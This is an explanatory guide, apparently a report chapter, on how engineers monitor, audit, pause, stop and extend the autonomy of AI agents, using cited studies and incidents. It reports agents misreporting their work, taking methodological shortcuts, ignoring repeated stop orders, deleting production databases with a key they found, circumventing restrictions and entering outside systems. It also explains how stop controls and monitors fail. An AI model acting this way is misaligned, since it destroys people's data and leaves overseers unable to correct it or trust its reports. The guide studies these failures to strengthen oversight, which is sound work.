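Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the few signs that reveal a failure while someone can still act on it. They find that builders often show whatever is easy to display, such as a scrolling list of tool calls. The right selection depends on the task and the reader. An expert doing high-stakes work may need the detailed trace, while a novice may do better with alerts and a short summary.

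The drawback is that somebody has to know in advance which signs matter. Two cases from the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork show how important it is to choose the right ones.

### One fly that stood for the group

The laboratory tested agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a light turned on and off, and software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate each fly's average speed for each condition, then average across the group.

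The agent produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the limits the researchers had set for a correct answer. The researchers didn't discover until they reviewed its steps that the agent had skipped the calculation for each fly and used one fly with plenty of data in place of all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 6, and an agent that uses only the third fly also gets 6. If it used only the fifth fly, it would get 10 and probably fail the check. Even when the agent's figure matches the average, it doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before claiming that the light affects flies in general.

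Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A stricter limit on the final figure might not have helped, because the figure was nearly correct. A count of the flies that contributed to it would have exposed the shortcut without anyone having to read the trace.

### A plot that shows whether the analysis is sound

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo started with a simple plot of how far forward the tips of the left and right front legs were over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in going on to the labels.

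The agent then has to convert position into speed, smooth out the noise and apply a cutoff, counting the leg as swinging above 20 millimetres a second and planted below that. It must apply the cutoff only while the fly is walking, because a leg that moves during grooming isn't taking a step. Ryo's later plots showed the speed, the cutoff and the walking periods together. A trained classifier might also label the legs well, but Ryo liked the cutoff because he could see on the screen how it worked.

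One serious error may not show up in the plots. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, so the plot looks plausible. Catching the error takes a different check, such as comparing a few labels with the video at the moment a foot lands.

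Ryo could choose these plots because he knew how flies walk. The maintenance agent's overseer can similarly watch the number of customer orders, which should rise steadily through the day, so a sudden fall means something is wrong.

### Whether better displays help people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants. The agent's standard display lists every step alongside screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

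The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it read the wrong price there.

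In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared it with the standard display. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48). Their published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the linked checklist, people who found an error took 230 seconds rather than 271, but those who missed one were more confident in their wrong judgement, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

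Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the green ticks are a plausible cause of the rise in confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, so a tick could repeat the agent's error.

*Looks Fine to Me* measured how well 36 people using a coding agent detected errors. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

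In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but many of the extra checks could not have revealed the defect. One program, for example, added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a specific risk in the task, and in only two of the other 31. The tests probably don't explain the whole difference, because better programmers were likely better at both choosing tests and making repairs. Still, an overseer with ten minutes should use them to test for a specific failure, such as ignored refunds.

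### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Many overseers read only the message the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with tool-call logs from a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, a message mentioned about one in 11 of the agent's actions.

Most of what the reports left out was probably unimportant, since readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all 40 files" counted as covering only one. More worryingly, reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct it, so a reader can't tell from a report's coverage that something has gone wrong.

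Reports also resembled the plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it. This measure compared only broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, so it can't show that any particular statement was false. But it suggests that reports are least informative when the agent has departed from its plan, which is when the overseer most needs them. For example, the report "I replaced the library, ran the tests and fixed what failed" matches the maintenance agent's plan but omits the deleted table.

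Agents can also report things that didn't happen. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or by using a different source from the one requested. They suggest testing for this by asking an agent to summarise a deleted file, which a reliable agent will say it can't do. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the same model writes the explanation, which may be fluent but wrong.

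A company might use another model to compare the report with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this on 99 statements that simple rules couldn't match to an action. The model marked 66 as supported, but a person reading the same logs marked only 36. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and a company should compare its own model's verdicts with a person's before relying on such a check.

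Records that the agent doesn't write are better evidence. The version history shows which files changed, including any tests the agent deleted, but not what happened in a database. Test results show whether the code still does what the tests cover, if a separate program runs the tests from a copy the agent can't edit. External records show the effect of the agent's actions on the world. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trials, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

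The trace needs the same care because it mixes two kinds of record. The software around the agent logs each tool call automatically, while the agent writes the commentary between calls. The logged calls are much better evidence, though they show what the agent asked a tool to do and not always what the tool did.

### Deciding what the engineer should hear, and when

The engineer can set up reporting for the maintenance agent in four steps:

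1. Name the failures that would matter most, beginning with those that are hard to undo.
2. For each one, find the earliest sign that appears in a record the agent doesn't write.
3. Send an alert if the harm would grow before the end of the day and a person could do something about it. Put other signs in a daily digest, and use audits for failures that have no reliable sign.
4. Link every statement in the digest to the steps in the trace that support it.

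| Failure | Early sign | How the engineer learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' orders disappear | The orders table shrinks, or the payment provider has more new payments than the shop has new orders | Alert |
| The agent leaves the approved plan | It asks for access to a system that the plan doesn't mention | Alert |
| The agent is stuck | The same test has failed for an hour | Alert |
| The agent weakens a test in order to pass it | The number of tests falls, or a test file changes | Digest |
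| The agent reaches a good result by a bad method | None that is reliable | Random audit |

Some signs are easy to find. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, a simple search for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder, matched 0.3% of actions. At that rate, the maintenance agent's 400 actions would produce about one match a day. Many would be harmless deletions inside the workspace, which the engineer could exclude from the search.

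A vaguer sign can make alerts useless. Suppose a sign accompanies 80% of harmful actions but also 5% of harmless ones. If the agent takes 100 outward actions a day and one on average is harmful, the sign produces about five false alerts a day and 0.8 real ones, so only one alert in seven is real. If the engineer can tighten the rule to match only 1% of harmless actions while still catching 80% of harmful ones, nearly half of the alerts will be real. If not, the sign belongs in the digest, unless the harm is severe enough to justify the interruptions. An alert can also trigger an automatic pause, which the next section covers.

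A digest for one day of the library replacement might look like this. All the details are invented.

> **Maintenance agent: Tuesday, 5 p.m.**
>
> **Needs your decision**
> - The agent requested permission to change the format of the orders table in the live database (action 287). It describes the table as unused, but the database shows 180 new rows in it today.
>
> **Unexpected changes**
> - The agent deleted three refund tests (actions 301–303), leaving 409.
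> - Two of the 61 changed files are outside the folders named in the plan (actions 144 and 150).
>
> **Actions outside the workspace: 100 of 400**
> - The agent installed 52 packages, sent 31 changes to the separate branch, sent 9 messages to colleagues and made 7 approved changes to live records. The monitor blocked one other action (action 222).
>
> **Independent checks**
> - 408 tests passed and one failed.
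> - The live shop has 18,420 orders, up 180 since yesterday. The payment provider reports 180 new payments.
>
> **The agent's own summary (not verified)**
> - "The new payment library works. All tests pass except one, which depends on an unused table."
>
> **Today's random audit**
> - The change to the invoicing program (actions 61–98) was selected for review.

A program fills in everything in the digest except the agent's summary, using the tool log, the version history, the database and the payment provider's records. Each action number links to that step in the trace. The engineer can read the digest in two or three minutes and see that the "unused" table is in use and that the agent's summary leaves out the deleted tests. Someone who read only the summary might have approved the change to the table.

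The digest puts problems first because a long list of passed checks can create the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. It also lists only what each check found. The matching totals of 180 make a large loss of orders unlikely, but they don't show that the shop charged each customer the right amount.

Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention research tools that go further by recording which tool result supports each claim as the agent writes it. These links save the engineer from searching the trace, but the engineer still has to open the link and judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

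### Watching, digests and audits compared

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers both monitored agents during the work and reviewed the work afterwards. How much to use each method depends on what it misses and how much attention it takes. The times below are illustrative and assume an eight-hour day and a five-day week.

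| Method | What it misses | Engineer's time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Harm that happens faster than a person can react, and anything that passes while attention drifts | 40 hours |
| Alerts, about six a day at three minutes each | Failures with no known sign | 1.5 hours |
| Daily digest, ten minutes including the links | Failures that no item measures; it also arrives too late to prevent harm earlier that day | 50 minutes |
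| Random audit of one finished task a day, half an hour each | Most one-off errors; it also comes after any harm | 2.5 hours |

Watching an agent continuously takes as long as the work itself, and people can't sustain it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Catching a mistake may also depend on luck. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. Watching makes more sense for a short, risky operation, such as the ten minutes in which the agent applies its changes to the live shop.

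The other three methods together take just under five hours a week, almost all the time the engineer has at an hour a day. Reducing the false alerts from five a day to one would free about an hour a week for approvals or longer audits.

Random audits are better at finding a bad habit than a single bad action. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut like the one with the fly in 10% of its tasks. Five audits have a 41% chance of including at least one of those tasks (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 audits, about a month's work, have an 88% chance. If the auditor recognises the shortcut only half the time, the chance of finding it within a month falls to 64%. If the agent takes the shortcut in only 1% of tasks, even an auditor who always recognises it has just an 18% chance of finding it in a month. So the engineer should audit every task that could do serious harm and choose at random only among the rest.

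The engineer has to randomly choose which task to audit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% of practitioners said they paid more attention to important or risky work. That is sensible, but someone who audits only work that looks risky will miss failures in work that looks routine. The agent shouldn't be able to predict which task the engineer will pick, or it might behave differently on that one.

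Just after an alert may also be a good time for an audit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But moving the day's audit to just after an alert adds no work, and the engineer may read the trace more sceptically then.

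## When and how to intervene

Suppose the engineer gets an alert that the orders table in the live shop has lost 200 rows. The maintenance agent, which is still working, may be deleting customers' orders, or the shop's own clean-up program may have moved old ones to an archive. Shutting the agent down could waste a day's work and leave a database change half made, but more orders could be lost while the engineer waits for an explanation.

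### From a question to a shutdown

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers let people slow, pause or isolate an agent as well as terminate it, and that companies match the response to the severity of the problem. The table lists seven interventions, from lightest to heaviest.

| Intervention | What it preserves | What it costs | When it comes too late |
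|---|---|---|---|
| Question the agent or check its records | All the work | A few minutes; the agent's answer may be wrong | When the next action could do lasting damage before the answer arrives |
| Redirect it to another method or goal | The useful work so far | Some rework; the agent may keep old assumptions | When the harmful action has already run |
| Pause it | The work, and the choice of what to do next | Idle time | When the harm takes seconds, or comes from a command already sent |
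| Narrow its permissions | The parts of the task that don't need the lost access | Failed steps; the agent may look for another route | When it has already used the access |
| Undo its changes | The company's data | Repair time, and any good work built on the change | When no backup remains, or the effect has left the company |
| Withdraw its passwords and keys | Every system it has not yet reached | Other programs that share a key stop working | When data has already leaked |
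| Shut it down | Whatever it has not yet damaged | Unsaved work, and possibly a half-finished change | When it has handed the job to another program |

The engineer can skip steps or combine them. For example, making the agent's database access read-only would protect the orders while the agent keeps editing code in its workspace. This disrupts less work than a full pause, but it works only if the agent has no other credentials for the database.

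*When Users Change Their Mind* tested agents built on six models by interrupting them during web tasks to add to, revise or withdraw part of the request. The new instructions generally improved the results, but even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions the user had just overturned. So after redirecting the maintenance agent, the engineer should watch its next few actions.

### When a pause is worth its cost

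Let p be the probability that the agent is doing harm, H the further harm it would do while the engineer investigates, and C the cost of pausing it. The engineer should pause the agent when:

**p × H > C**

Harm the agent has already done doesn't count towards H, because a pause can't prevent it. The engineer's time doesn't count towards C, because the engineer has to investigate either way.

Suppose an agent causes a harmless anomaly by editing two files outside the folders named in the plan but within its workspace. An engineer needs ten minutes to check the edits. If an idle agent costs the company $30 an hour in delay, pausing it during the check costs $5. If the edits are a mistake, letting the agent continue wastes ten more minutes, which also costs $5. Pausing would break even only if the engineer were certain the edits were a mistake, so the engineer should read the files while the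 agent keeps working.

The shrinking orders table is different. Suppose an agent deleting orders does $200 of damage a minute, or $2,000 over a ten-minute investigation. Pausing the agent costs $5 in idle time, plus perhaps $15 for the expected cost of fixing any database work the pause interrupts. That $20 is worth paying if the chance that the agent is deleting orders is above 1%. The clean-up program usually causes such a drop, so the engineer puts the chance at 5%, which means a pause prevents an expected $100 of damage. Over 100 such alerts, pausing would cost $2,000 and prevent about $10,000 of damage, although about 95 of the pauses would be unnecessary.

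A shutdown needs stronger evidence because it costs more. If lost work and restarting cost $150, the break-even chance is 7.5%, so a 5% chance of deletion justifies a pause but not a shutdown. The pause gives the engineer time to improve the estimate. If the archive has no new rows, a deletion becomes much more likely, and the engineer should revoke the agent's database password before restoring anything.

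These figures assume that the engineer sees the alert immediately. If they are at lunch for an hour, an agent that is deleting data could do $14,000 of damage before the investigation ends, which makes the expected loss $700. A program that pauses the agent automatically would prevent nearly all of that loss, for about $50 in idle time and cleanup. Automatic pauses suit alerts about fast, lasting harm. For an agent stuck on the same test for an hour, a message to the engineer is enough.

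The estimates are rough, and the formula leaves out how frequent false pauses affect the engineer. After dozens of them, the engineer may press "resume" without looking, much as people approve prompts by habit. Excluding the clean-up program's known transfers from the alert would be better than demanding more evidence before every pause.

The company should also write down in advance which signs call for a pause, because people may fail to use even an obvious stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. An engineer who suspects that an AI agent is doing something wrong has less evidence than those riders had, and may also worry that stopping it will ruin a colleague's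 work.

### A stop has to work without the agent's cooperation

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting them. A screenshot that Willison reposted shows what she sent from her phone:

- **6:00 p.m.** She asked what was going on.
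- **6:01 p.m.** She told the agent not to do that.
- **6:02 p.m.** She wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- **6:03 p.m.** She wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands, so Yue ran to the computer hosting it. The agent stopped only when she killed every process on the machine, according to her message to it, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

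Yue thought her large inbox had made the software condense the conversation and lose her instruction to wait. That may explain why the deletions began, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. An order in the chat works only if the model reads it and obeys. Killing the processes works whatever the model does, which is why the *Singapore Consensus* calls for stop controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning. The maintenance agent's engineer should have such a control on their phone and test it on a harmless job first.

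Missing controls may be common. Perez used two language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 cases. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while in cases of informational or economic harm, mostly nobody had clear authority to stop the system. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a database of harms will leave out many systems that people stopped in time.

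### What a stop has to reach

Stopping an agent may not stop the commands it has already sent. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user cancelled a command that took 30 seconds. In all three trials, the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. An engineer who cancels a deletion should therefore check the database before believing the message.

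In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used toolkits for building agents. In all six, under some conditions, an action took effect after the toolkit had reported a cancellation. Five of the six let a person approve an action before it runs. In all five, if the agent started two actions together and only one needed approval, the other went ahead while the first waited for approval. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of these toolkits, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 in later steps did.

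How often this matters depends on the agent. Khan tested several models on tasks designed to provoke the problem. GPT-4o combined a risky action with others in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did no harm. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through, and it blocked all the violations in his tests. However, he was testing his own program, and it can't stop an action that reaches a database by another route.

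Whoever stops an agent also needs to deal with its queued jobs and subordinate agents. The maintenance agent may have scheduled a clean-up for midnight, or started a second agent to update the invoicing program. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every task that an agent hands to others, so that those tasks can be stopped too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that a stop should also withdraw any open approval requests. Otherwise, a colleague unaware of the problem might approve one later.

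The main reason not to stop everything instantly is that doing so can leave operations half-finished. Suppose the agent is moving 18,420 orders into a new table and has moved 6,000 when the engineer presses stop. The shop now has orders in two places, and its programs may read only one of them. Chemical plants pose a similar problem. Perez explains that an abrupt shutdown can itself release dangerous material, so operators shut a plant down in a set order. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act rarely helps with questions such as what a safe state is.

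A company whose agent is moving orders to a new database table can define a safe stopping point beforehand. If the agent moves the orders in a single transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, stopping it partway leaves the old table intact. If the job is too big for one transaction, the agent can move 500 orders at a time, and an ordinary stop can wait for the current 500 to finish. If the agent is deleting orders instead of moving them, the engineer should stop it without waiting.

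Resuming an agent has its own risks. Khan found that in LangGraph, an action that finished before the pause could run again afterwards. Setting an order's status to "paid" a second time does no harm, but repeating a refund would refund the customer twice. Before restarting the maintenance agent, the engineer should find out which actions took effect and tell the agent, since it may otherwise proceed as if the cancelled ones never happened.

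### Undoing can do more damage than the original mistake

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, stopped his agent in time and then lost his data during the clean-up. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), gives the approximate times:

- **26 February, 10 p.m.** Grigorev has Claude Code set up a new website using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what it manages. That file is on his old computer. He sees a long list of systems being created, asks why, and cancels the operation, but some duplicates already exist.
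- **Between 10 and 11 p.m.** He tells the agent to remove only the duplicates, and gives it an archive from the old computer to help identify them. The agent unpacks the archive and replaces the current file with the old one, which lists his live course platform. He doesn't notice.
- **11 p.m.** The agent says it would be cleaner to have Terraform delete everything on its list. That sounds sensible to Grigorev, so he lets it. The command destroys the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.
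- **27 February, 12:30 a.m.** After Grigorev pays for faster support, Amazon's staff find a copy that he can't see in his own account.
- **27 February, 10 p.m.** The database is back.

Grigorev's first intervention was quick and correct. He then mistakenly treated the clean-up as safer than the original job, although it involved deleting things from an account that also held live data. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and has a program restore one each night to check that it works.

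An AI agent can delete data too fast for anyone to stop it. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of his company, PocketOS, along with its backups. The agent used a key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane alerted Railway, the company that hosted the database, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and he had restored a three-month-old backup.

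Railway eventually recovered everything, according to the host's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also changed its system so that customers can reverse such a deletion within 48 hours. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With this delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have been soon enough.

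In both cases, only the hosting company had access to the one complete, recent copy. The *Singapore Consensus* holds whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects, which may mean the platform as well as the company using the agent. A company should find out what its host can restore, and how quickly, before an accident happens.

Restoring a backup can erase newer data. If the maintenance agent did delete the 200 orders, restoring last night's copy of the whole database would bring them back but erase today's new orders. The engineer should instead restore the copy to a separate database and add only the missing rows to the live one. Some effects can't be reversed from a backup. The company can send a correction after a wrong email or replace a leaked password, but it can't make people forget what they have read.

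### Pausing a model and restoring it

A company can also pause an agent for all its users, as OpenAI did in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it.

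OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and added the monitor described earlier, which can pause a session and ask the user. After replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, OpenAI restored limited access. It has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt people less often when nothing is wrong.

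Because of the replays, the restart depended on evidence that the safeguards could catch the original failures. The maintenance agent's engineer could run a similar test by giving the agent a copy of the database containing the oddly formatted table, and checking that it asks before deleting the table or that something blocks the deletion. One success would prove little, because agents behave differently from run to run. If the agent still deleted the table half the time, one replay would miss the problem half the time, but five would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

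OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not say how many sessions it had run, and a few weeks may be too short to reveal a rare failure. If one session in 1,000 went badly wrong, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 500 sessions. The pause also covered only one model. Perez recounts that in the same month, OpenAI agents in a test with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

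### When months pass before anyone can act

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents released to the Australian parliament. All times are Australian.

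| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
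| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |

Many reports give 84 days between access and notification, counting from the US date. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything, so the harm may have been small. But the weakness that let the agent in stayed open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

About 60% of the delay passed before OpenAI noticed, another third before it told the agency, and the rest before the agency acted, so a better stop button would not have shortened it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the prime minister as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough. The minister responsible for the agency admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day.

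A company whose agent works with outside systems should keep a named contact for each one and warn that person privately while the company is still investigating. An early report may be wrong, and publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. These are reasons to wait before telling outsiders, but they are not strong reasons to delay a private warning for a month.

### Agents that stop and ask

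Agents sometimes intervene in their own work. In 20 of 100 runs of Khan's cancellation task, Claude looked up the facts and then replied to the user without taking the risky action. Grigorev's agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. Agents can raise such doubts before any outside record shows a problem, so their questions are worth a few minutes of the engineer's attention.

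Khan calls this kind of caution "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee". OpenAI's long-running model is evidence for his view, because it kept going where earlier models had usually stopped. Written rules don't make this caution reliable either. Crane's agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless requested, but it deleted the database and wrote afterwards that it should have asked first.

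An agent can ask only about doubts it has, and the maintenance agent had none about the old table. The mistakes that an agent's questions miss are therefore likely to be the ones it is most confident about, and its explanations will sound confident too. The engineer may also get used to being asked and assume that silence means all is well. So the alert on the orders table should pause the agent whether or not it has raised a concern.

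## Extending and withdrawing autonomy on the record

After a few months of digests and audits, the engineer can use the maintenance agent's record to decide how far to trust it, letting it do more of what it does well and less of what it does badly. Users of coding agents already give them more freedom over time, but it is less clear that they have good reason to.

### How users loosen their control

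Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

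Anthropic takes this to mean that, as users gain experience, they stop approving each action beforehand and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each action.

The two trends may have a simpler connection. Suppose that people, regardless of experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent act automatically. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though nobody has become better at monitoring. These rates are hypothetical, but the study doesn't rule them out because it gives no separate figures for the two kinds of session.

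Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are a select group, and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Others may have switched off approval prompts out of habit or irritation, since Claude Code then asked about every action by default. Anthropic acknowledges the effects of harder tasks and the default setting.

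Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have learned to trust Claude, or the model may have improved and needed less correction. The study shows that people give agents more autonomy, but not how many harmful actions they stop afterwards.

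### What a clean record proves

Suppose an engineer audits n randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true fault rate is p, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which gives a simple upper limit at the 95% confidence level:

**highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After 300 audited actions without a fault, the fault rate could still be 1%, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 300 audits. The maintenance agent takes 100 outward actions a day, so a 1% fault rate would mean one harmful action a day, the rate assumed at the beginning.

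*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to clean audits. If an auditor recognises only a share d of the faults, the number of clean audits needed to rule out a fault rate above p becomes 3 ÷ (p × d). An auditor who finds half of all faults therefore needs 600 clean audits to rule out a rate above 1%.

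| Fault rate to rule out | Harmful actions by the maintenance agent | Clean audits needed if the auditor finds every fault | Clean audits needed if the auditor finds half | Time for the larger number, at 30 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | One a day | 300 | 600 | 20 working days |
| Above 0.1% | One every 10 days | 3,000 | 6,000 | 200 working days |
| Above 0.01% | One every 100 days | 30,000 | 60,000 | 8 years |

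The rule treats each action as independent, but the agent's actions within a task are related. If it misunderstands a database, it may get every change to that database wrong. Three hundred actions from three tasks therefore provide much less evidence than 300 from a hundred tasks.

The engineer should also decide in advance when to start counting and how many actions to audit. If the rule is instead to promote the agent after any run of 300 clean actions, even an agent with a 1% fault rate will eventually qualify, on average after about 1,940 audited actions, or 65 working days at 30 a day. A plan that allows one minor fault needs more evidence, since 475 actions with at most one fault support about the same 1% limit as 300 with none.

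### How clean the record has to be

Under the cost rule for approval prompts, the company can stop reviewing once it has shown that the chance of harm is below k ÷ (L × c). With the earlier figures for a change to a live record (a $2 review, a $2,000 loss and an 80% catch rate), reviews cost more than they save when fewer than 0.125% of changes are harmful.

To show this, an auditor who also recognises 80% of faults needs 3,000 clean changes. The sample digest listed seven such changes in a day, so collecting 3,000 would take about 430 working days.

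The target is easier to reach if the automated monitor stays in place. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful changes, the agent's own fault rate can be as high as 0.74% before a person's review is worth $2. The agent can then reach the target with 510 clean changes, which takes 73 working days.

For the command that could lose $1 million, the company should keep the review permanently, however good the agent's record looks. A half-hour review at $30 pays for itself unless the chance of harm is below about 1 in 27,000, and showing that would take 100,000 clean commands. At five a week, the company would need nearly 400 years, or 65 with the monitor in place.

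### A procedure for the maintenance agent

With these targets, the engineer can extend the agent's autonomy in five steps:

1. **Choose one type of task in one environment.** "Correct a single customer record in the live shop" is narrow enough, but "database work" is not. As *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out, evidence that an agent analyses well isn't evidence that it can safely act alone.
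2. **Set the evidence in advance.** The company writes down the number of audits, the starting date, what counts as a fault and who will decide. An action that the monitor or the engineer blocked counts as a fault, even though it did no damage.
3. **Widen one limit at a time.** The agent might get permission to correct ten records a day without asking, while deletions stay forbidden and the monitor stays on. If the engineer also gave it a new tool that week, a fault would be harder to trace to either change.
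4. **Keep sampling.** The engineer continues to audit some of the corrections at random, because the old record covers only the old conditions.
5. **Tighten immediately when the evidence no longer applies.** The agent goes back to asking after a serious incident, a new model version, a new tool or a move to another system. A person has to approve any return to the wider limit.

The cap in step 3 also limits the damage from a bad decision, because an agent allowed only ten corrections a day cannot spoil 18,420 orders overnight.

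A person should make the decision in step 2 because the record alone isn't enough to determine it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy as the level of accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. Two companies with identical records could reasonably choose differently if only one could afford the loss.

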